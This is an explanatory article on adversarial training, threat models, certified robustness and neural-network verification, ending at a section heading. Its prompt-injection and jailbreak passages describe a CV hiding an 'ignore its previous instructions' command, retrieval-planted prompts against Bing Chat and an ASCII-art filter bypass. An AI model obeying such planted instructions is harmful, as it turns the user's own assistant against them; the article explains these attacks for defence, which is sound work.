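# Adversarial training and restricted operating domains: what they guarantee, what they do not, and what must be added

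## What a robustness guarantee claims

Adversarial training means training an AI model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to answer them correctly. Restricting the operating domain means limiting the conditions, subjects or tasks for which people may use a system. For example, a delivery robot might run only in dry weather, or a chatbot might discuss only a shop's orders. Engineers use both methods to make systems robust, meaning that they keep behaving correctly when inputs are unusual or hostile. Developers sometimes call the result a guarantee, but how much is guaranteed depends on details the word leaves out, starting with who chooses the inputs.

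### Test scores and chosen inputs

A developer normally measures a model on test data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. The score, an average over the test examples, is a good estimate of how often the model will err on further inputs from that source. An attacker, however, does not draw inputs from that source at random.

A network's accuracy under random noise can be far higher than its accuracy under smaller changes chosen to fool it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.64% of the test images. They then searched for the smallest change that would make the network misread each image. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random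 noise nearly twice as large as these changes caused no errors, and noise about five times as large caused 5% errors. The failures lie in small regions of the input space that random sampling almost never hits.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, one that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input value by ε, each in the direction that favours the wrong answer, moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. This effect grows with *n* even though the limit on each shift stays the same. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the effects of 784 small shifts add up. Random noise pushes the total up as often as down, so most of it cancels. With weights of equal size, its typical net effect is ε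 × *m* × √*n*, equivalent to only 28 of the attacker's shifts. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images had an error rate of 99% when the researchers shifted the pixels by 0.25 in this way. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness.

More random testing does little to close the gap. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure. An attacker who can inspect the model can find failures faster by computing how the error changes as the input changes, then adjusting the input to increase the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the error, so Nicolas Papernot, a speaker at the workshop behind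 the US National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), described the attack as training with the roles swapped.

Models can fail without an attacker when inputs differ from their training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fish, and adds that people cannot always intuit which inputs will look different to a model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says that a model trained without data from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them. The study also says that models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside what they learned from, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the model itself to keep a system inside its domain.

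### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. At the 2019 National Academies workshop, Bo Li showed video of a car approaching a stop sign on which her team had stuck black and white rectangles. A human driver would still have recognised the stop sign, but the vision system labelled it "Speed Limit 45" until the car was very close, perhaps too close to stop.

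A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a chatbot that blocks a forbidden word but answers when users draw the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in content a model reads, that diverts the model from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one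 sequence of tokens (the fragments it divides text into), and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat in *Not what you've signed up for*, by planting prompts in material the system was likely to retrieve.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two attacks on language models by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, and in a prompt injection, a third party works against the intent of the user. The two need different remedies, because closing the user's account removes the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, such as one hidden in an email that the user's assistant reads.

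### The threat model

An online retailer might run a language-model assistant that answers questions about orders, reads emails from customers, and can issue refunds. At least five things can go wrong with this assistant.

| Threat | Who wants what | Access | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | A user wants, for example, instructions for making a weapon | The chat window | Any message, over many tries |
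| Malicious email | An outsider wants a refund that nobody owes them, or another customer's address | None to the assistant itself; they can send it mail | The text of the email |
| Unfamiliar request | Nobody means harm; a customer asks something the developer did not foresee | Ordinary use | Whatever customers happen to write |
| Stolen model | A thief wants to use the model without restrictions, or to rehearse attacks on it | A full copy | Every input, and the parameters too |
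| Mistaken refund | Nobody means harm; the assistant misreads an honest complaint | Ordinary use | Ordinary emails |

For threats that involve an attacker, the retailer needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. The makers of a malware detector care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Similarly, using an email to get a refund from the retailer's assistant is theft, which is more serious than the nuisance of a garbled reply.

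The standard terms for an attacker's knowledge are *white-box*, for an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and *black-box*, for one who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *Grey-box* covers cases in between. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible output or only the finished text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" attacker, who has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it. A stranger writing to the retailer is close to a no-box attacker.

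Security practice is to assume a strong attacker, even though most real attackers have no copy of the model. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues carry over from cryptography, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a key. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that someone who extracts a model's parameters and architecture can then mount more powerful white-box attacks. If someone stole the retailer's model, any robustness claim that assumed black-box access would no longer hold.

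What the attacker is able to change defines the *attack set*, all the inputs that the threat model allows. Research on images usually takes every image *x′* within a fixed distance of an original *x*:

A(*x*) = { *x′* : D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε }

Here D measures how different two images are. If D is the largest change to any one pixel, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The definition is precise enough for mathematics, and its rationale is that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

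Many attacks fall outside a set defined by small changes to an input. A malware author has no reason to keep changes small as long as the program still does its damage. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimising anything. A limit on distance does not help the retailer either, since a fraudster can write an entirely new email, so the retailer's attack set should include every email that the mail system will accept. The description of the attack set should also cover the attacker's resources. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the attacker's budget of queries, computation and time among the assumptions that bound the attack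 space.

### A sentence with blanks

With those parts in hand, any guarantee of robustness has the form of a sentence with blanks:

> For every input in ____, the property ____ holds against an attacker who ____, with probability at least ____, provided that ____.

Suppose the retailer's supplier advertises an assistant that is "99% safe against prompt injection". This leaves almost all of the blanks empty. The property might be that no refund goes out, or only that the assistant does not repeat a test phrase. The inputs might be last year's published attacks. The 99% is also ambiguous. If it means that each attempt fails with probability 0.99, and attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 500 emails has about a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. If it means that 99% of the fraudster's possible aims are out of reach however often they try, the retailer is much better protected.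 An *attack success rate* may likewise be a share of attempts or a share of target tasks, so anyone who reports one has to say which. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, adds that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

A completed version might read: "If the payment service checks each amount against a correct order record, it is certain that no email, even from a sender who knows everything about the assistant, will lead to a refund above the price of the order." This claim is narrow, since it permits refunds that aren't owed, up to that price. But readers can see what it covers and what would have to be false for it to fail.

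Specifying what a guarantee covers also determines what would refute it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to withstand any change to an image whose size, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, is at most 1.5. An attack that succeeds under a different measure of size may show that the defence has little practical use, and is worth publishing for that reason, but it does not refute the claim.

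### Three grades of support

The same robustness claim can rest on very different evidence. The weakest is that *no known attack succeeds*, meaning that people have tried to break the system and failed. This supports a claim only about the attacks they tried and the effort they spent at the time. Such a claim can quickly become outdated. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Much of the field has no stronger evidence. Vassilev and colleagues observe that many protections are used because they appear to work in practice, without the formal security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies.

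Other evidence shows that *failures are rare on a sampled distribution*. The tester draws inputs at random from some source and counts the failures. If *n* independent trials produce none, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. So if the retailer checks 3,000 genuine complaints and finds no mistaken refund, it may conclude that the rate is probably under one in 1,000. At 2,000 complaints a day, that means no more than about two mistaken refunds daily on average, a cost it can budget for. The inference holds only while complaints resemble the sample. A new product line may invalidate it, and it never applied to the fraudster, who will resend any email that works.

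The strongest support establishes that *no input in the set can succeed*. For a model, this takes a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in the stated set (some certificates hold only with a stated probability). The defender then need not worry about how ingenious the attacker is, even about attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker stays inside the set and the deployed system is the one in the proof. Somebody must define both the set and the property exactly, and "the reply is not harmful" is much harder to define than "the label does not change".

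The grades do not rank systems by safety. A proof that a shift of a few brightness levels cannot change how a system reads a stop sign does not cover the rectangles of tape. For a car on a public road, the failure of long, well-funded attempts to fool it with tape may be better evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues defend work on small perturbations because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though resisting them does not imply robustness to realistic attacks.

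The claim doesn't have to be about the model, either. The refund ceiling in the completed sentence above holds for every possible email because ordinary code in the payment service compares two numbers, and a developer can check that code without understanding the model. Different threats call for constraints in different places. Training the model to refuse does little against someone who steals its parameters, because they can train the refusals away. A login page doesn't stop the assistant from misreading an honest complaint.

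Constraints on the retailer's assistant can go in four places. The model's developer can train it to refuse forbidden requests and ignore instructions inside emails. The retailer can restrict the operating domain to questions about orders and pass everything else to staff. It can also control access by requiring customers to log in, capping the number of messages they send, and keeping the model's parameters where outsiders cannot copy them. The payment service can control actions by rejecting any refund above the price of the order, or holding large refunds for a person to approve, regardless of the model's output.

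## Adversarial training of classifiers

Adversarial training is easiest to understand in a *classifier*, because the right answer is easy to define. A classifier is a model that gives each input one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Adversarial training does the same, but on the worst version of each training image that the attack set allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

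min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of L(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *θ* its parameters. In the inner maximum, the attacker adds to the image the change *δ* from the permitted set *S* that raises the loss *L* the most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss under these worst-case changes.

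### One training step

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The standard attack set lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. Developers usually search this set by *projected gradient descent*, which moves the image towards a higher loss in small steps and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, a training step on a photograph of a horse goes like this:

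1. Add a random change to the photograph, within the limit of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells, for each of the 3,072 colour values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Shift every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result, so that any value more than 8/255 from the original goes back to that limit.
4. Repeat the shift and the clipping until there have been ten shifts.
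5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photograph, with "horse" still as the correct label.

Without the clipping, ten shifts could move a value 20/255 from where it started. The training program processes a thousand or more images at a time and computes new attacks for each batch, because the attacks have to work against the current model. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with these attacks takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

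Searching for attacks to train on is worthwhile because training on random changes gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with a single gradient step, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The same kind of model misclassified 17.9% after training on such attacks. After training on random changes of the same maximum size, it still misclassified 86% in one version and 90% in another.

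### Why the search proves nothing

The inner maximum in the objective is the worst loss over the attack set, but projected gradient descent only finds a lower bound on it. The search follows the slope of the loss from one starting point and may stop at a local peak while a higher one lies elsewhere in the set. When it finds no input that the model misclassifies, there may be none in the set, or the search may have missed one, and the training run does not show which.

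The model trained on single-step attacks resisted those attacks, but Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview of the field, that other attacks could break it by using more computation. Training with quick searches can also fail abruptly. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a fast training method called FreeAT kept 40% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images when the limit was 8/255, but 0% at 16/255, where another fast method, N-FGSM, kept 19%. A likely cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

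Researchers test a trained model with stronger attacks than the one used to train it, commonly AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This gives better evidence of robustness, but only against known attacks. A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which takes other methods and more computation.

### A linear example

For a linear model, the worst case can be calculated directly, without a search. Suppose a model has three input features with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and its weighted sum for some example is on the correct side of the decision threshold by 0.06.

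To lower the total, an attacker should reduce the first and third inputs and raise the second. If each input moves by ε, the margin shrinks by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. Moving only the first input shrinks the margin by half the distance moved.

| What the attacker may change | Largest loss of margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, by up to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Every input, by up to 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
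| The first input alone, by up to 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

The guarantee in the top row is proven, but only for attacks in the attack set. It gives no protection if the limit rises to 0.08, or if the attacker changes only one of the three inputs but moves it further.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training of a model of this kind subtracts the worst possible loss of margin, ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, before computing the training loss. Shrinking all the weights doesn't help in itself, since halving them and the threshold halves both the margin and the amount subtracted. Training has to find weights that give a larger margin relative to the sum of their absolute values. This criterion changes with the attack set. If the attacker may change only one input, the worst loss of margin depends on the largest single weight instead of the sum.

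Deep networks show the same dependence. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 models against an attacker who may change only 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but without the usual small limit on how much each pixel changes. Models trained against other kinds of attack kept about 6–7% accuracy, while a model trained on few-pixel attacks kept about 32%.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

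Researchers report a trained model's *clean accuracy*, the share of test images it labels correctly without an attack, and its *robust accuracy*, the share it labels correctly under a specified attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also reports how well an ordinary model does on the same task, which most papers leave out. It uses 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public catalogue that tests them all with AutoAttack.

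The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue, for changes of up to 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images, but ordinary models typically score around zero under attacks of this size, so adversarial training has achieved a lot. An attacker with full access to the most robust model can still make it mislabel about a quarter of the test images. The newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024, so better ones may exist now.

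| Task and limit on changes | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

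(Gaps are differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. "Total size" is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.)

The last column is the better measure of the drop in score caused by adversarial training itself, because it leaves out the effect of an older or weaker network design. But the comparison is inexact for 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, because nobody had published an ordinary score for exactly the same design and he used a closely related one. With exact matches only, the average gap ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four tasks. The gap also grows with the difficulty of the task, so the CIFAR-10 figures may be too optimistic for harder problems.

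Whether a loss of this size is worth accepting depends on how often the model is attacked. Goodfellow suggests comparing models on the mixture of clean and attacked inputs they will face. If all errors are equally harmful, the two CIFAR-10 models above can be compared by their overall accuracy. When a share *q* of inputs are attacks, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its accuracy is 99.5% × (1 − *q*), and the robust model's is 93.6% × (1 − *q*) + 75.28% × *q*. The robust model is more accurate when *q* is above about 7.3%. In Goodfellow's own example, with two ImageNet models, the threshold is 7.1%.

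Few services receive that many attacks, so by this calculation most should keep the ordinary model. But that conclusion depends on the calculation's assumptions. Goodfellow points out that attackers may target a weak model more often, and that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Errors also rarely do equal harm. Admitting an intruder through a security gate, for example, is much worse than labeling a cat as a dog in a photo album.

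### Would more computation solve it?

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy was stuck because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, one of these takes the form

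loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images, and the other letters constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. More parameters shrink one term and more images shrink another, but *E* stays however much anyone spends.

The formulas indicated that earlier teams had trained networks too large for their data. By correcting this, the researchers set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The researchers' own best models had needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

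To find out why there should be a ceiling, the team had three people label the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, first in their attacked versions and then in the originals. They mislabelled more than a third of the attacked images, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

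With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning they no longer matched their labels. Some had become a blur. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the human judges made the same mistake as the model. Excluding the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This undermines the usual reason for the 8/255 limit, that such a small change cannot alter what a picture shows. On images this small, it sometimes can, and a model that kept the original label would then be wrong about what the picture now shows. The human evidence is thin, since it comes from three people who all belonged to the research team. The forecast extends far beyond any model they trained. It is also based on 2024 training methods, and the researchers hoped that more efficient ones would change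 it.

### Attack types outside the training

An attacker need not use the kind of change that the developer trained against. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version with four attacks. The standard per-pixel attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255, another attack limited the total size of the change, a spatial attack shifted parts of the image slightly, and the last altered the image's colours.

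| What the model trained on | Clean accuracy | Under per-pixel attack | Under spatial attack | Withstands all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Spatial changes | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| The worst of all four each time | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual changes | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

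Training on per-pixel changes gave almost no protection against spatial ones, and training on spatial changes gave even less against per-pixel ones. This is because the per-pixel attack set is defined by how much each pixel's value changes. If the edge of a dark object moves by one pixel, the picture looks the same, but the values along the edge may change by far more than 8/255. A per-pixel limit wide enough to include such shifts would also include changes that ruin the image.

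Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would do well both inside these limits and on attacks that are harder to measure. By 2018 he judged that this hadn't happened, because the best defences were optimised directly for the benchmark and failed outside it. Even a digit classifier that had withstood months of public attacks within its per-pixel limit broke when attackers limited the sum of the changes instead. He called the exercise a toy game, valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult.

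One response is to train on all the attack types at once. The fourth row of the table shows that this helps, but the classifier is less robust to each type than if it had been trained on that type alone. Each added type also increases training time, and the developer has to anticipate every type.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a broader attack set, containing every image that looks the same as the original to a person. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it by passing the original and the altered image through a second neural network and measuring how much its internal activations differed. They tested this measure against about 14,000 judgements from online workers, who saw pairs of images for a second each and said whether they were the same. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with these judgements.

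The model trained on this set (last row of the table) withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of images, more than the model trained on all four, although its own training included none of them. It also withstood spatial attacks better than the model trained specifically on them. But its clean accuracy was only 71.6%, some 15 points below that of the model trained on per-pixel changes, and its protection against per-pixel attacks was much weaker. A variant that measured distance with the network being trained kept 82.4% clean accuracy and withstood all four attacks on 21.9% of images.

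This widens the attack set, but the set still excludes changes that people can see, such as the rectangles stuck on the stop sign. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for the perceptual set left their best CIFAR-10 model with 9.8% accuracy.

### Bounds for attacks nobody planned for

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) address this problem mathematically in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They suppose a developer trains a model against a *source* set of attacks, and the model then faces a larger *target* set that includes the source set. They ask how much worse the model can do on the target set.

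They treat the model as two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and one that turns features into a label. The *variation* of the features over an attack set is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an image in the set, averaged over images. The worst image in the source set and the worst in the target set both lie in the target set, so their features can differ by no more than the variation over the target. If the loss can change only so fast as features change, it follows that

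(worst-case loss on target) − (worst-case loss on source) ≤ *ρ* × *σ* × (variation over target)

where both losses are averages over images, *ρ* limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and *σ* limits how fast that output changes with the features.

But a developer cannot measure variation over an attack set they don't know. Dai and colleagues therefore also require an *expansion function*, which gives an upper limit on the variation over the target based on the variation over the source. Such a function is easy to find in the linear example above, with the total as the only feature. When every input may move by 0.05 either way, two totals can differ by at most 0.10. When every input may move by 0.08, they can differ by at most 0.16. The ratio is 1.6 for any weights, so lowering the variation in the smaller set also lowers it in the larger one.

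No such function exists for some pairs of attack sets. If the source set contains only the original image, its variation is zero for every model, so we can't infer anything from it about a larger set. Dai and colleagues proved that the function exists for certain linear models and attack sets that limit the size of changes. For neural networks, they had only measurements from 315 saved versions of one design, which were consistent with the function existing. They also warn that the bounds can be quite loose. Under the theorem, robustness carries over to a new attack set if that set is related to the old one in a particular way. Nobody can check this relation for an attack that hasn't been thought of yet, so the theorem does not guarantee protection against whatever an attacker may invent.

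The idea did lead to a better training method, in which Dai and colleagues added a penalty for variation to ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images on which one network withstood a range of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. Adding the penalty to perceptual training worked better. Accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss of clean accuracy, although the share of images classified correctly under all four other attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

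### New errors in a robot

Average accuracy doesn't show where a model's extra errors occur, and for a machine that moves, their location can matter more than their number. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network detects hand gestures in camera images to switch following on and off. Another maps laser scanner readings to one of seven motor commands.

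The researchers trained versions of the gesture network with single-step attacks limited to one or two brightness levels out of 255, changes too small for people to notice. They then tested each version in seven scenarios, such as bright sunlight or an operator in a surgical mask. The ordinary network and the one trained with a limit of one level each misread two gestures in a way that switched the robot on or off. The network trained with a limit of two levels made 18 such errors, spread across all seven scenarios.

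They used a generalised form of adversarial training to train the steering network never to command forward motion when the scanner detected something within 20 centimetres ahead, using a certified method at three levels of strictness. The ordinary network completed all seven of its driving scenarios, while the certified ones completed five, four and none. The two milder versions failed only when driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers. Learning not to advance on an obstacle had made them worse at driving forward near one, and neither could get round a group of boxes or down a narrow hallway.

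The ordinary network was not safe either. The researchers found scanner readings that made it command forward motion with a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot. The certified networks could not issue that command in the same situation. So the training produced the intended property but made the robot worse at ordinary driving. The experiment was small, with one robot, fewer than 3,000 training examples for each network, and a gesture network in which only the last few layers were retrained. Larger networks with more data might lose less performance.

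The rule, however, involves only a distance and a command, so ordinary code could enforce it by blocking forward motion whenever a reading ahead falls below 20 centimetres. The network that passed all seven scenarios would not need retraining.

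## Proofs of robustness inside a fixed bound

The calculation behind a certificate covers the whole attack set at once, which an attack search does not. For the three-input linear model, that calculation was the sum over the weights. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, such as carrying ranges of values through the network or taking a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

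### Carrying ranges through the layers

*Interval bound propagation* takes the range of values that the attacker can give each input and computes the range that each neuron's output can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is smallest when *a* is lowest and *b* is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when *a* is highest and *b* is lowest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. No input in the attack set can make the output fall outside [0.5, 1.1].

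*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer, using the centre *μ* of each range and its radius *r*, which is half its width:

new *μ* = *W* × *μ* + *c*  and  new *r* = |*W*| × *r*

Here *W* holds the layer's weights, |*W*| the same weights without their minus signs, and *c* the layer's constants. In the example, the centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the same range as before. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The method applies it to both ends of the range. After the last layer, every label has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the set can change the answer.

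These ranges always include every possible value, but they are often too wide. Suppose a wrong label's score is 2*a* − *b* and the right label's score is 2*a* + *b*, with a range of [0.9, 1.5]. The right label always wins by 2*b*, which is at least 0.2. But the two ranges overlap between 0.9 and 1.1, so comparing them cannot prove this. The comparison allows *a* to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other, which is impossible. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains, interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, and each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the layer before, so the excess grows with depth.

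In this small case, subtracting the formulas before putting in the ranges leaves 2*b*, which has a range of [0.2, 0.6], so the proof succeeds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) accordingly describes the aim of the method as a lower bound on the differences between the right label's score and the others. But a ReLU between layers can prevent this simplification. If a neuron's range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and no single linear formula covers both. Stronger verifiers enclose the neuron's behaviour between straight lines, or split the problem into two cases and prove each separately. Splitting is exact, but 20 such neurons can produce more than a million cases.

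### Training networks to be provable

*Certified training* makes the ranges part of the training loss. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the procedure, which also applies to ordinary networks. The training program passes a range around each example through the model, then adjusts the parameters to raise the lower bound for the correct class above the upper bounds for all the others. Large weights widen the ranges, so training pushes the parameters towards values that keep the ranges narrow. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it reduces an upper bound on the loss for every input in the set.

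The loss of accuracy is large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained with recent methods of this kind. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label.

| Task and limit on changes | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
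|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 per value | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At the 8/255 limit, the certified network labels 57% of untouched photographs correctly, while the most robust adversarially trained model labels 75.28% correctly even under attack. A better attack could lower the 75.28% but not the certified network's proven accuracy of 35.49%, and part of the gap may come from differences in network design and training data. Still, a developer who insists on proof at this limit gives up much accuracy on untouched photographs.

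At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one but may be more robust. Verification ran out of time on some images and left them undecided. If all of the wide network's undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.61%, while the standard network could reach at most 72.62%.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

In the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. To solve a problem, a verifier had to prove the stated property or find an input that breaks it. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them by proving the property.

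The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of those properties let the attacker change only one pixel, while others allowed changes to every pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were much harder to verify. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties for two image transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, with changes of up to 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per property. This test excluded images that simple methods could certify.

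Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The designers had also removed most images they could successfully attack, and they warn that this makes the test poor at exposing false proofs. In other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its result here needs independent checking.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Three verifiers solved all 186 problems on a family of aircraft turn-advisory networks, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs. On traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning verifier found counterexamples to 36.

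### Voting on noisy copies

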